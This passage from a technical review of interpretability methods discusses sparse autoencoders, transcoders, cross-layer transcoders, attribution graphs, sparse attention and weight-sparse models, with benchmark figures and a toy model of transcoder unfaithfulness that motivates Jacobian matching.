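Karvonen also tested whether lower cross-entropy makes the latents more useful by fine-tuning public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 15 million tokens and running SAEBench before and after. Besides RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which the previous section described, the relevant tests are sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from one or a few latents. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, then removes the latents for gender and checks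 whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart on balanced data.

After the fine-tune, ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP but getting worse on RAVEL and on a test of removing knowledge from the model. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because their initial reconstructions were worse, or because shrinkage had distorted their latents. Sparse probing uses only the latents' values, so the ReLU SAEs' improvement on it means that the fine-tune also changed when or how strongly their latents fire.

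The fine-tune slightly lowered SCR and TPP for the SAEs that Karvonen trained from scratch, which also had TopK encoders. This is the reverse of its effect on the public SAEs, and the reason may simply be that the tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and also tracked the scores of several SAEs during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's actual quality when the test removed many latents. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

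The audit gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise from the random seed. These thresholds come from one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and they help to judge the scores that Chen and colleagues report for their own SAE at the same layer, before and after adapting the model:

| Test (latents used or removed) | Original model | Adapted model | Change | Smallest reliable change |
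|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1) | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing (5) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| SCR (10) | 0.253 | 0.260 | +0.007 | 0.031 |
| SCR (500) | 0.325 | 0.342 | +0.017 | 0.086 |
| TPP (50) | 0.128 | 0.184 | +0.056 | 0.083 |
| TPP (500) | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.039 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 |

Only one of these changes exceeds its threshold, and barely, though Chen and colleagues describe the improvements as meaningful. The largest gain was on SCR with 100 latents, from 0.400 to 0.526, but it looks like an outlier because the scores with 50 and 500 latents hardly moved. TPP improved at every number of latents they tried, which is more than one would expect from independent noise, but TPP is one of the two tests that failed the audit. The safest reading is that adapting the model did not clearly help or harm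 the latents.

The audit also weakens the case against full end-to-end training. Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs did worse on tests including RAVEL, TPP, SCR and absorption, which measures how often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. The TPP and SCR results are now weak evidence. RAVEL appears more reliable because its main score varied very little between seeds, although one of its parts was noisy. Chanin did not audit absorption. There is still some evidence that end-to-end training gives less useful latents.

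The experiments show that cross-entropy is a poor goal on its own. Two SAEs can have nearly the same cross-entropy and differ on RAVEL, and a correction with very few parameters can lower cross-entropy substantially without changing the SAE's set of latents. Low cross-entropy is still useful for circuit analysis, where it means smaller error terms that are less likely to contain something important. Karvonen expects fine-tuned SAEs to help there but did not test them on circuits.

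Lower cross-entropy can even come with less faithfulness. *ScopeSAE* chooses, for each token, the layer whose activation matters most for the prediction, and inserts the SAE's reconstruction there. Before the decoder was fine-tuned, this made the model predict text better than the original did, by 0.20 nats, but its KL divergence was 495, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Fine-tuning the decoder cut the KL divergence to 98 but turned the gain of 0.20 nats into a loss of 0.07. This was still an improvement for someone who wants to explain the original model, since the original's mistakes are part of what needs explaining.

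### Sparse attention under a limit on the loss

Cross-entropy can also serve as a limit that training must respect while it pursues something else. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with a model whose own attention they make sparse. They give each attention head a gate for every pair of tokens. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors the head uses to match token $i$ with token $j$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate lets no information through. Training then solves

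$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb E\,|A_l| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\tau$ is the highest cross-entropy allowed. An automatically adjusted weight on the cross-entropy enforces the limit. It falls while the model is below $\tau$, so that training closes more gates, and rises when the model exceeds it. An additional KL term keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

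GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, an average of fewer than ten per head on the 64-token passages used in training, and its cross-entropy rose from 3.48 to 3.501 nats. The open model OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its cross-entropy rose from 2.24 to 2.287 nats.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. In a task where GPT-2 has to copy a letter from earlier in the text, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks Draye and colleagues tested, the sparse model's circuits needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections. They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. In the sparse version, 16 times fewer pairs of tokens were enough to explain how one latent influences another through attention.

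The objection to adapting a model around an SAE is stronger here, because these changes aim to reorganize the computation. The original GPT-2 spreads the copying task over 61 heads, and a circuit of 9 heads in the sparse version does not explain what the other 52 do in the original. The sparse circuit might be a cleaned-up form of the same mechanism, since its heads follow a pattern that earlier work found in ordinary models. The objection matters less to anyone who can choose which model to deploy, because they could deploy and study the sparse one.

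## Training experiments: imitating what a layer computes

A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents serve as a substitute for the MLP's computation. Researchers can then trace effects from the latents of one layer to those of another through the transcoders' weights. An SAE on the MLP's output is given that output and trained to reconstruct it, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show how the MLP computed it, whether or not the loss also includes the model's predictions.

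### Why the links between latents become fixed

Suppose an early latent $i$ responds to Polish surnames, and a researcher wants to know whether it helps to activate latent $j$ in a later layer. If both belong to SAEs with an ordinary MLP between them, the effect of one on the other is

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i},$$

where $y$ is the MLP's output. The second factor depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active, so it changes from token to token. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, an experiment on one sentence can show that the surname latent matters there. It can't show whether the latent matters in other sentences, or whether an English surname would have had the same effect.

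A transcoder removes the MLP from this path, leaving the fixed dot product described earlier. Only the value $z_i$ then depends on the text, apart from the rescaling before each block. Attention heads can also carry the contribution to another token, in which case the strength of attention also varies with the text.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these weights by working out what some latents in GPT-2 small do without looking at the words that activate them. Multiplying a latent's reading direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one latent in the first layer, the top tokens were surname endings such as "kowski" and "chenko". They also traced the strongest links back from a latent in layer 8 to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed correctly that the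 layer 8 latent fires on semicolons inside citations, as the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Fixed weights are harder to use across a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between latents that were never active on the same token in a sample of about 150 million tokens. A link like that probably has no effect on real text, and it may exist only because millions of latents share one residual stream. They filter such links out by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$, from latent $i$ to latent $j$, by a statistic of how the two activate together:

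$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb E[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb E[z_j]}.$$

The result is much easier to interpret, but it depends on the text distribution, whereas the original quantity was appealing because it did not depend on the text. It also works poorly for links where one latent suppresses another, because the two are rarely active together.

### The first comparison with SAEs

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of transcoders with SAEs, using GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained several of each with different sparsity penalties, replaced one MLP's output with the output of each, and measured cross-entropy on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given L0, the transcoders matched or outperformed the SAEs on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size.

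The experimenters tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used it for SAEs too, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched the transcoders. But the transcoders had the harder task, because the SAEs received as input the same activation they had to reproduce. Even equal performance would favour transcoders as a tool for studying circuits.

The transcoder's latents were about as easy to interpret as the SAE's. The researchers examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. They used an SAE trained on the MLP's input so that both sets of latents had the same input.

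Dunefsky and colleagues also tested the transcoder on a known behaviour. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. They kept only the top few transcoder latents or MLP neurons in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 kept, latents preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all two-digit years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not recover all of the original model's performance.

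### Skip transcoders and the question of a fair comparison

Paulo and colleagues trained skip transcoders, which add the linear path described earlier, directly from the MLP's input to the predicted output. They compared SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, and only SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. All the SAEs and transcoders used TopK encoders and were trained on 8 billion tokens, with squared error as the only loss.

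To score readability, they had Llama 3.1 70B describe about 500 latents per component from texts that activate them. The same model then used each description to decide whether a new text activates the latent (detection) and whether the tokens highlighted in a text are the ones that activate the latent (fuzzing). Each score below is the average of the two accuracies, and each cell lists the SAE, plain transcoder and skip transcoder in that order.

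| Model | Active latents | Cross-entropy increase (%) | Readability score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 | 72.4 / 82.1 / 83.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 | 69.5 / 80.6 / 84.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 | 75.6 / – / 86.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 | 74.5 / – / 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 | 78.2 / – / 82.1 |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every row. On Gemma, they degraded the model a third as much as SAEs did. Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and use skip transcoders instead.

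The gain in cross-entropy seems to come mostly from the linear path. The plain transcoders damaged Pythia-160M's predictions more than the SAEs did, and the damage grew when the number of active latents doubled, which suggests that training had some problems. The linear path adds few parameters (about 1% in Pythia-160M), but it acts on every token and L0 does not count it. The SAEs had no comparable path. A fairer control would be to subtract the best linear prediction from the MLP's output and train an SAE on what remains.

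The readability gain does not depend on the linear path, because the plain transcoders had most of it too. Part of the gain may come from transcoders reading the MLP's input, which may be easier to describe than the output that an SAE usually reads when it is trained on MLP outputs. In the blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues, where the SAE and the transcoder both read from the input, the difference was only 41 to 38. That test was small, but it suggests that the change in where the latents read could account for a good part of the improvement.

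### Selecting whole sublayers

With 32 active latents, a transcoder's output is a combination of 32 writing directions, whereas an MLP in Llama 3.2 3B can write in all 3,072 dimensions of the residual stream. The linear path of a skip transcoder is one response to this limit. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose another, which they call a Mixture of Decoders. It selects a few whole linear maps on each token instead of a few directions:

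$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,W_n^\top u, \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}(G^\top x), \qquad u = \phi(E^\top x).$$

Here $u$ is a dense hidden vector of the same size as the original MLP's, and $\phi$ is an ordinary nonlinear function. The matrix $G$ determines which of the $N$ maps, or experts, are active, and the numbers $a_n$ set their strengths.

Storing a full matrix for each of the 86,015 experts used in a single layer of Llama 3.2 3B would take 2.16 trillion parameters, which is too many to store. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build every expert from one shared matrix $D$. Each expert rescales the columns of $D$ by its own vector $c_n$, so the matrix for expert $n$ is $W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$. This reduces the layer to 604 million parameters, the same number as in the transcoder they compare it with. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, rescaling leaves the rank of $D$ unchanged,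 so every expert's output can span as many dimensions as the original MLP's.

The sum also simplifies. If the rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$, then

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = (C^\top a) \odot (D^\top u),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The right-hand factor is what an ordinary dense MLP would output, and the active experts turn each of its coordinates up or down.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The Mixture of Decoders raised cross-entropy less than transcoders and skip transcoders at every sparsity level, and its loss hardly changed as they reduced the number of active experts. At the sparsest settings, its squared error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoders'. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder latents at detecting concepts, such as a news topic, and at steering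 the model's text.

They also had GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M each generate 32 tokens from the first four words of 512 web texts, before and after replacing one MLP. The share of continuations identical to the original model's necessarily fell with length for every method, but it stayed far higher with the Mixture of Decoders than with the others. The paper prints the start of the first eight continuations for each model. With the Mixture of Decoders, the printed text matched the original's in seven of the eight for Pythia and four for GPT-2. With a transcoder, it matched in three for Pythia and none for GPT-2.

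These results are impressive for output faithfulness, but the design makes a good match easy to reach. If one expert is active on every token with strength 1, its vector $c_n$ consists of ones, and $E$ and $D$ are copies of the original MLP's weights, then the layer reproduces the MLP exactly with a single active expert and explains nothing. Trained layers move somewhat in this direction. Oldfield and colleagues report that these layers learn a shared expert that performs a common base transformation, though they can be trained without it with slightly worse results.

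The links between layers are also no longer fixed. An active expert contributes $a_n W_n^\top u$, and the direction of this vector changes with $u$, which is dense and has no labels. Knowing which experts are active is therefore not enough to know what they contribute. This may not matter to someone who wants readable token labels that take little compute, but it loses the fixed links that made transcoders attractive for circuit analysis.

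### Replacing every MLP at once

The experiments described so far replace one MLP and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in their 18-layer model with a CLT. They trained it, like the transcoders above, to minimize the squared error of the MLP outputs, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%.

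*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the 50% agreement with the original model measured by Ameisen and colleagues as the figure for full replacement. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which has many easier tokens, should be higher. In the same test, agreement was lower for transcoders trained separately at each layer with the same total number of latents.

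An error of 11.5% can change half of these predictions because the errors build up. Leave attention aside and put a separate transcoder at each layer. Let $x_\ell$ be the original input to the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ the amount by which the replacement model's input differs from it. Then

$$\Delta_{\ell+1} = \Delta_\ell + \mathrm{TC}_\ell(x_\ell + \Delta_\ell) - \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\Delta_\ell + \epsilon_\ell,$$

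where $J_\ell$ is the transcoder's matrix of derivatives at $x_\ell$ and $\epsilon_\ell$ is its error on the original input. Each layer adds a new error and also transforms all the earlier ones. Suppose every one of 17 MLPs adds an error of length 1 and lengthens the existing error by 10%. If all the errors point the same way, the total at the end is about 40. If they point in unrelated directions and nothing amplifies them, it is about 4.

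The approximation also assumes that $\Delta_\ell$ is small. When it is not, the transcoder receives inputs unlike its training data, different latents activate, and its error can be much larger than $\epsilon_\ell$. Even without this effect, high agreement at single layers does not guarantee high agreement overall. If each of 17 replacements independently left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only 50% of the time.

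One remedy is to train the transcoders with all the replacements in place, so that they learn to handle altered inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trained some of its transcoders this way as a control for its main method, which splits up the model's weights instead of its activations and trains on the model's output. The main method did better than transcoders trained on squared error, but the advantage might have come from the training signal rather than from splitting up the weights.

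As described earlier, joint training may teach later layers to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The partial swaps in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* help check for this. The KL divergence fell steadily as the researchers put back more of the target model's own layers. If the adapters had relied on later adapters to correct their mistakes, putting back an original layer would sometimes have made the predictions worse.

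### Adding the errors back for one prompt

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Run the CLT on the original activations to get its latents and its predicted MLP outputs.
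3. Subtract the predicted outputs from the real ones, which gives an error term for each layer and token.
4. Build a model from the latents, the error terms and the recorded attention patterns and normalization factors, with the last three held constant.

On this prompt, the corrected model has exactly the same activations and predictions as the original. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold of each latent, so the input to a latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the value $z_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads.

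Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. An algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. A person then groups latents with similar roles. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the graph shows three main paths. Each starts at "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" and activates latents that promote that word's first letter. These latents in turn promote "DAG".

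Because the attention patterns are recorded, the graph can't explain why the model attended where it did. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the step in which attention finds the word that followed the first "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

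### Checking the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues check the graph against the original model. They choose a group of latents, usually reverse the sign of their values, and add the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then run the later layers, with attention patterns still fixed, and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph.

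For example, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on "36+59=" has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 of 36 disturbed the second path and left the first mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 would. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

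They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, switching off each latent in turn and measuring the effect on later latents. The strength of influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is encouraging but somewhat overstates the graph's faithfulness. With attention fixed, a direct link between two latents is almost certain to pass the test, since the graph and the experiment use the same linear weights. Effects that go through an intermediate latent provide more meaningful evidence. In the case studies, the researchers also chose the range of layers with the largest effect and often had to push latents well beyond their natural values.

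A more demanding test is to make the same small change in both models and compare the effects on later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and they differed more with every layer after that. The largest CLTs did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones, although they matched the original model's predictions more often.

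### Matching the output without matching the response

The error terms guarantee the right output but can't help with the response to a change. Let $\delta$ be a small change in an MLP's input $x$. The corrected transcoder outputs $\mathrm{TC}(x) + e$, where $e$ is constant, so

$$\big(\mathrm{TC}(x+\delta) + e\big) - \big(\mathrm{TC}(x) + e\big) \approx J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,\delta,$$

while the original MLP changes by about $J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,\delta$. The error term cancels. The two respond alike only if their matrices of derivatives (Jacobians) agree, and squared error does not train for this directly. A transcoder could predict the right output at every point in its training data and still have the wrong slope there.

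Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. They found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these neuron-like latents typically made up about half of all activations in late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

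The neuron-like latents were also more stable across training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron-like latents may be the only consistent part of what transcoders learn about the MLP. Their figures make this less certain for wider transcoders, because with a million latents, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that recurred were neuron-like.

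The remaining latents are still meaningful. Transcoders had latents for specific two-word phrases, and the best one fired on its phrase in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Such latents may describe the text accurately and reduce squared error without corresponding to a step in the MLP's computation. Braun and colleagues had the same worry about SAEs trained only for reconstruction, and training to predict a layer's output instead does not seem to resolve it.

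A transcoder that replaces a single MLP can preserve the model's output well, increasing cross-entropy by around 1%. Replacing all the MLPs together still loses much of the model's behaviour unless one adds the errors back. Neither result establishes mechanistic faithfulness. The interventions give evidence for particular paths in particular prompts, mostly over a few layers. A CLT has a further weakness because its latents can write directly to later layers and so skip steps that the original model performs.

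### A separate model with readable weights

OpenAI researchers have tried a more radical alternative, in which a second, readable model does the same computation as the original. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, first trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough connections to follow by hand. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same training loss. The complete circuit that determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quote has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

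Such a model explains only itself, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also trained a sparse model to work in step with an existing dense one. Before every attention block and MLP, a pair of maps called a bridge converts activations between the two. The encoder $f_i$ turns the dense model's activation $h_i^{\mathrm d}$ into one for the sparse model, and a decoder does the reverse. Besides the usual loss on text, training penalizes errors in these conversions and the KL divergence of mixed runs:

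$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\mathrm d},\; S_i(f_i(h_i^{\mathrm d}))\big).$$

Here $y^{\mathrm d}$ is the dense model's prediction and $S_i$ is the sparse model from block $i$ onwards. A matching term covers runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Because the switch can happen at any block, the sparse model can't easily perform a step earlier or later than the dense model does. This trains for agreement at intermediate layers more directly than squared error at each layer does, but of the $2^L$ ways to mix $L$ blocks, it covers only those with one switch.

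They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model's quote circuit, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, changed this channel in the sparse model to its value for a single quote, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second task, the model has to put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Changing the corresponding channel also had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

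Gao, Rajaram and colleagues hand-picked both channels. The experiments show that the bridge translates two concepts correctly, but they do not test whether the nine connections of the quote circuit have counterparts in the dense model. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers do not expect to explain a frontier model completely this way. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of requests.

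## Toy models with known mechanisms

In a real language model, it is hard to check whether a sparse component follows the original model's steps, because nobody knows what those steps are. Even well-studied behaviours offer only a partial reference. For example, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested CLTs for GPT-2 small on the date task that Dunefsky and colleagues also used, because earlier work had mapped the task's circuit. But that map also comes from interpretability experiments, so if a CLT didn't match it, either could be wrong.

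A toy model avoids this problem because researchers choose its algorithm. They train a sparse component on its activations, as they would for a language model, and compare the latents with the steps they built in. The comparison can prove that a failure is possible and show what causes it, but not how often it happens in language models.

### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that faithfulness became a more serious concern with the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and a poor choice of latents makes the computation hard to follow without misrepresenting it. A transcoder is supposed to describe the computation itself, so it can be readable and predict outputs accurately while misrepresenting how the model computes them. Predicting one layer at a time limits how much the two computations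 can differ. Olah notes that two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. However, the transcoder and the model can still differ somewhat in how they compute a single layer's output.

Olah's toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

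Each $x_i$ is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right solution, with one latent per neuron. Its sparsity penalty used tanh, which levels off for large values, so the penalty was closer to a count of active latents than a plain sum of their activations would be. Transcoders trained with the plain sum tended to learn duplicate latents.

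Olah then changed only the training data, so that a fraction of the inputs were the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The original model does nothing special with $p$. Yet when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that contributes

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

If $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, the latent has the value 1 on the repeated point, where $p \cdot x = 3$, and writes exactly $p$. Other inputs activate it only if their first three numbers add up to more than 2.5, which is rare. Olah calls this a datapoint feature (here, a datapoint latent).

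The transcoder also has to switch off the three latents that would normally handle $p$. Olah found that their reading directions had rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$ is zero on $p$ and still correct when $x_1$ is positive and the other two are zero. But it also fires wrongly when $x_2$ alone is negative, and other latents have to correct this.

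Across many runs, the amount of memorization depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strongly training penalized active latents. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data and each active latent adds a penalty of $s$. Handling $p$ with one latent instead of three lowers the average penalty per input by $2rs$. Training favours the datapoint latent once this reduction outweighs the loss of accuracy on other inputs.

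Text collections contain many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the same incentive could exist in practice. But language models memorize some of these passages too, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for those. If a latent fires on only one passage, the texts that activate it can't show whether the model or the transcoder memorized that passage.

### Matching the response as well as the output

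On $p$ itself, the datapoint latent and the original model give the same output, but they respond differently to a small change. If the second number drops to 0.9, the original returns $(1, 0.9, 1)$ for the first three numbers. The datapoint latent's value falls to $2 \times 2.9 - 5 = 0.8$, so it returns $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$. The Jacobian captures this difference. For the first three numbers at $p$,

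$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the right implies that each output depends on all three inputs, which is false in the original.

There is also a more general reason to look at Jacobians. If neuron $i$ of a ReLU layer reads from direction $r_i$ and writes to direction $w_i$, the layer's Jacobian at $x$ is

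$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i\, r_i^\top.$$

Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. Both operations change the weights but not what the layer computes. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian, taken over many inputs, as a natural standard form for the mechanism of a single layer.

This suggests a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which Olah calls Jacobian matching:

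$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all the entries are added up. In the example, three entries are wrong by 1 and six by 2, so the penalty is $3 + 24 = 27$, even though the squared error of the output is zero.

Computing full Jacobians during training would be very expensive, because it takes a separate calculation for every input or output dimension, and a layer of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 of each. A random vector makes the penalty cheap to estimate. Let $D$ be the difference between the Jacobians, and let $v$ have independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, so that $\mathbb E[vv^\top] = I$. Then

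$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Dv\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb E\big[v^\top D^\top D\, v\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(D^\top D\;\mathbb E[vv^\top]\big) = \mathrm{tr}(D^\top D) = \lVert D\rVert_F^2.$$

The vector $Dv$ is the difference between how the two layers respond to a small change in direction $v$. Standard software for computing gradients can compute $Dv$ without building either matrix. In the example, if each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, the estimate is 75 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 11 otherwise. The average is 27, which is the correct value. A single estimate is noisy, but training averages over many.

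With this penalty in the loss, the datapoint latent disappeared, but the latents for the three affected numbers were still slightly rotated. Olah presents these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

A transcoder can also get the Jacobian right at a datapoint without learning the correct mechanism. Olah observed that it can create latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. Suppose the datapoint latent is still there, and a new latent with the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1.99)$ subtracts its value from the first output. On $p$ its value is only 0.01, so it adds almost nothing to a penalty on the sum of latent values. Yet it lowers the first output's dependence on $x_2$ from 2 to 0, the correct value. If $x_2$ then drops to 0.9, the new latent switches off and the output is as wrong as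 before.

The tanh penalty reduces the benefit of this trick because it is closer to a count of active latents, so a barely active latent is penalized as much as any other. Olah also suggests penalizing each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its reading and writing directions.

Even without cheating, a perfect match may not be desirable if the original layer stores its features in superposition. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value and nine small ones. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of a set of perpendicular input directions.) The large one comes from the active feature, and the small ones come from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten would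 copy this interference along with the mechanism. But the original model does respond in these nine directions, so a transcoder that leaves them out describes an idealized version of the layer.

### Jacobians in real language models

The published support for Jacobian matching as a training method comes from toy models. In real language models, researchers have measured how well Jacobians agree after ordinary training, usually by the cosine similarity between the two matrices.

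In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues made this comparison on the 18-layer model for which Ameisen and colleagues had trained their CLT. They compared transcoders with a layer that activates a few low-rank linear maps per token, similar to the Mixture of Decoders. At the same L0, the linear maps agreed with the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than the transcoders did, and larger transcoders seemed to agree less well than smaller ones.

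They attribute this to the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian, which has one term per active latent and so has rank at most the number of active latents. This limits how closely it can match the MLP's Jacobian, whatever training loss is used. If all 2,560 singular values of the MLP's Jacobian were equal, a transcoder with 50 active latents could reach a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{50/2560}$, or 0.14. The singular values of real Jacobians are less even, so the limit is higher.

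Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and nearly all of it came from the neuron-like latents. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders with the same number of active units, and came fairly close to the ceiling. There is therefore some room for a Jacobian penalty to help.

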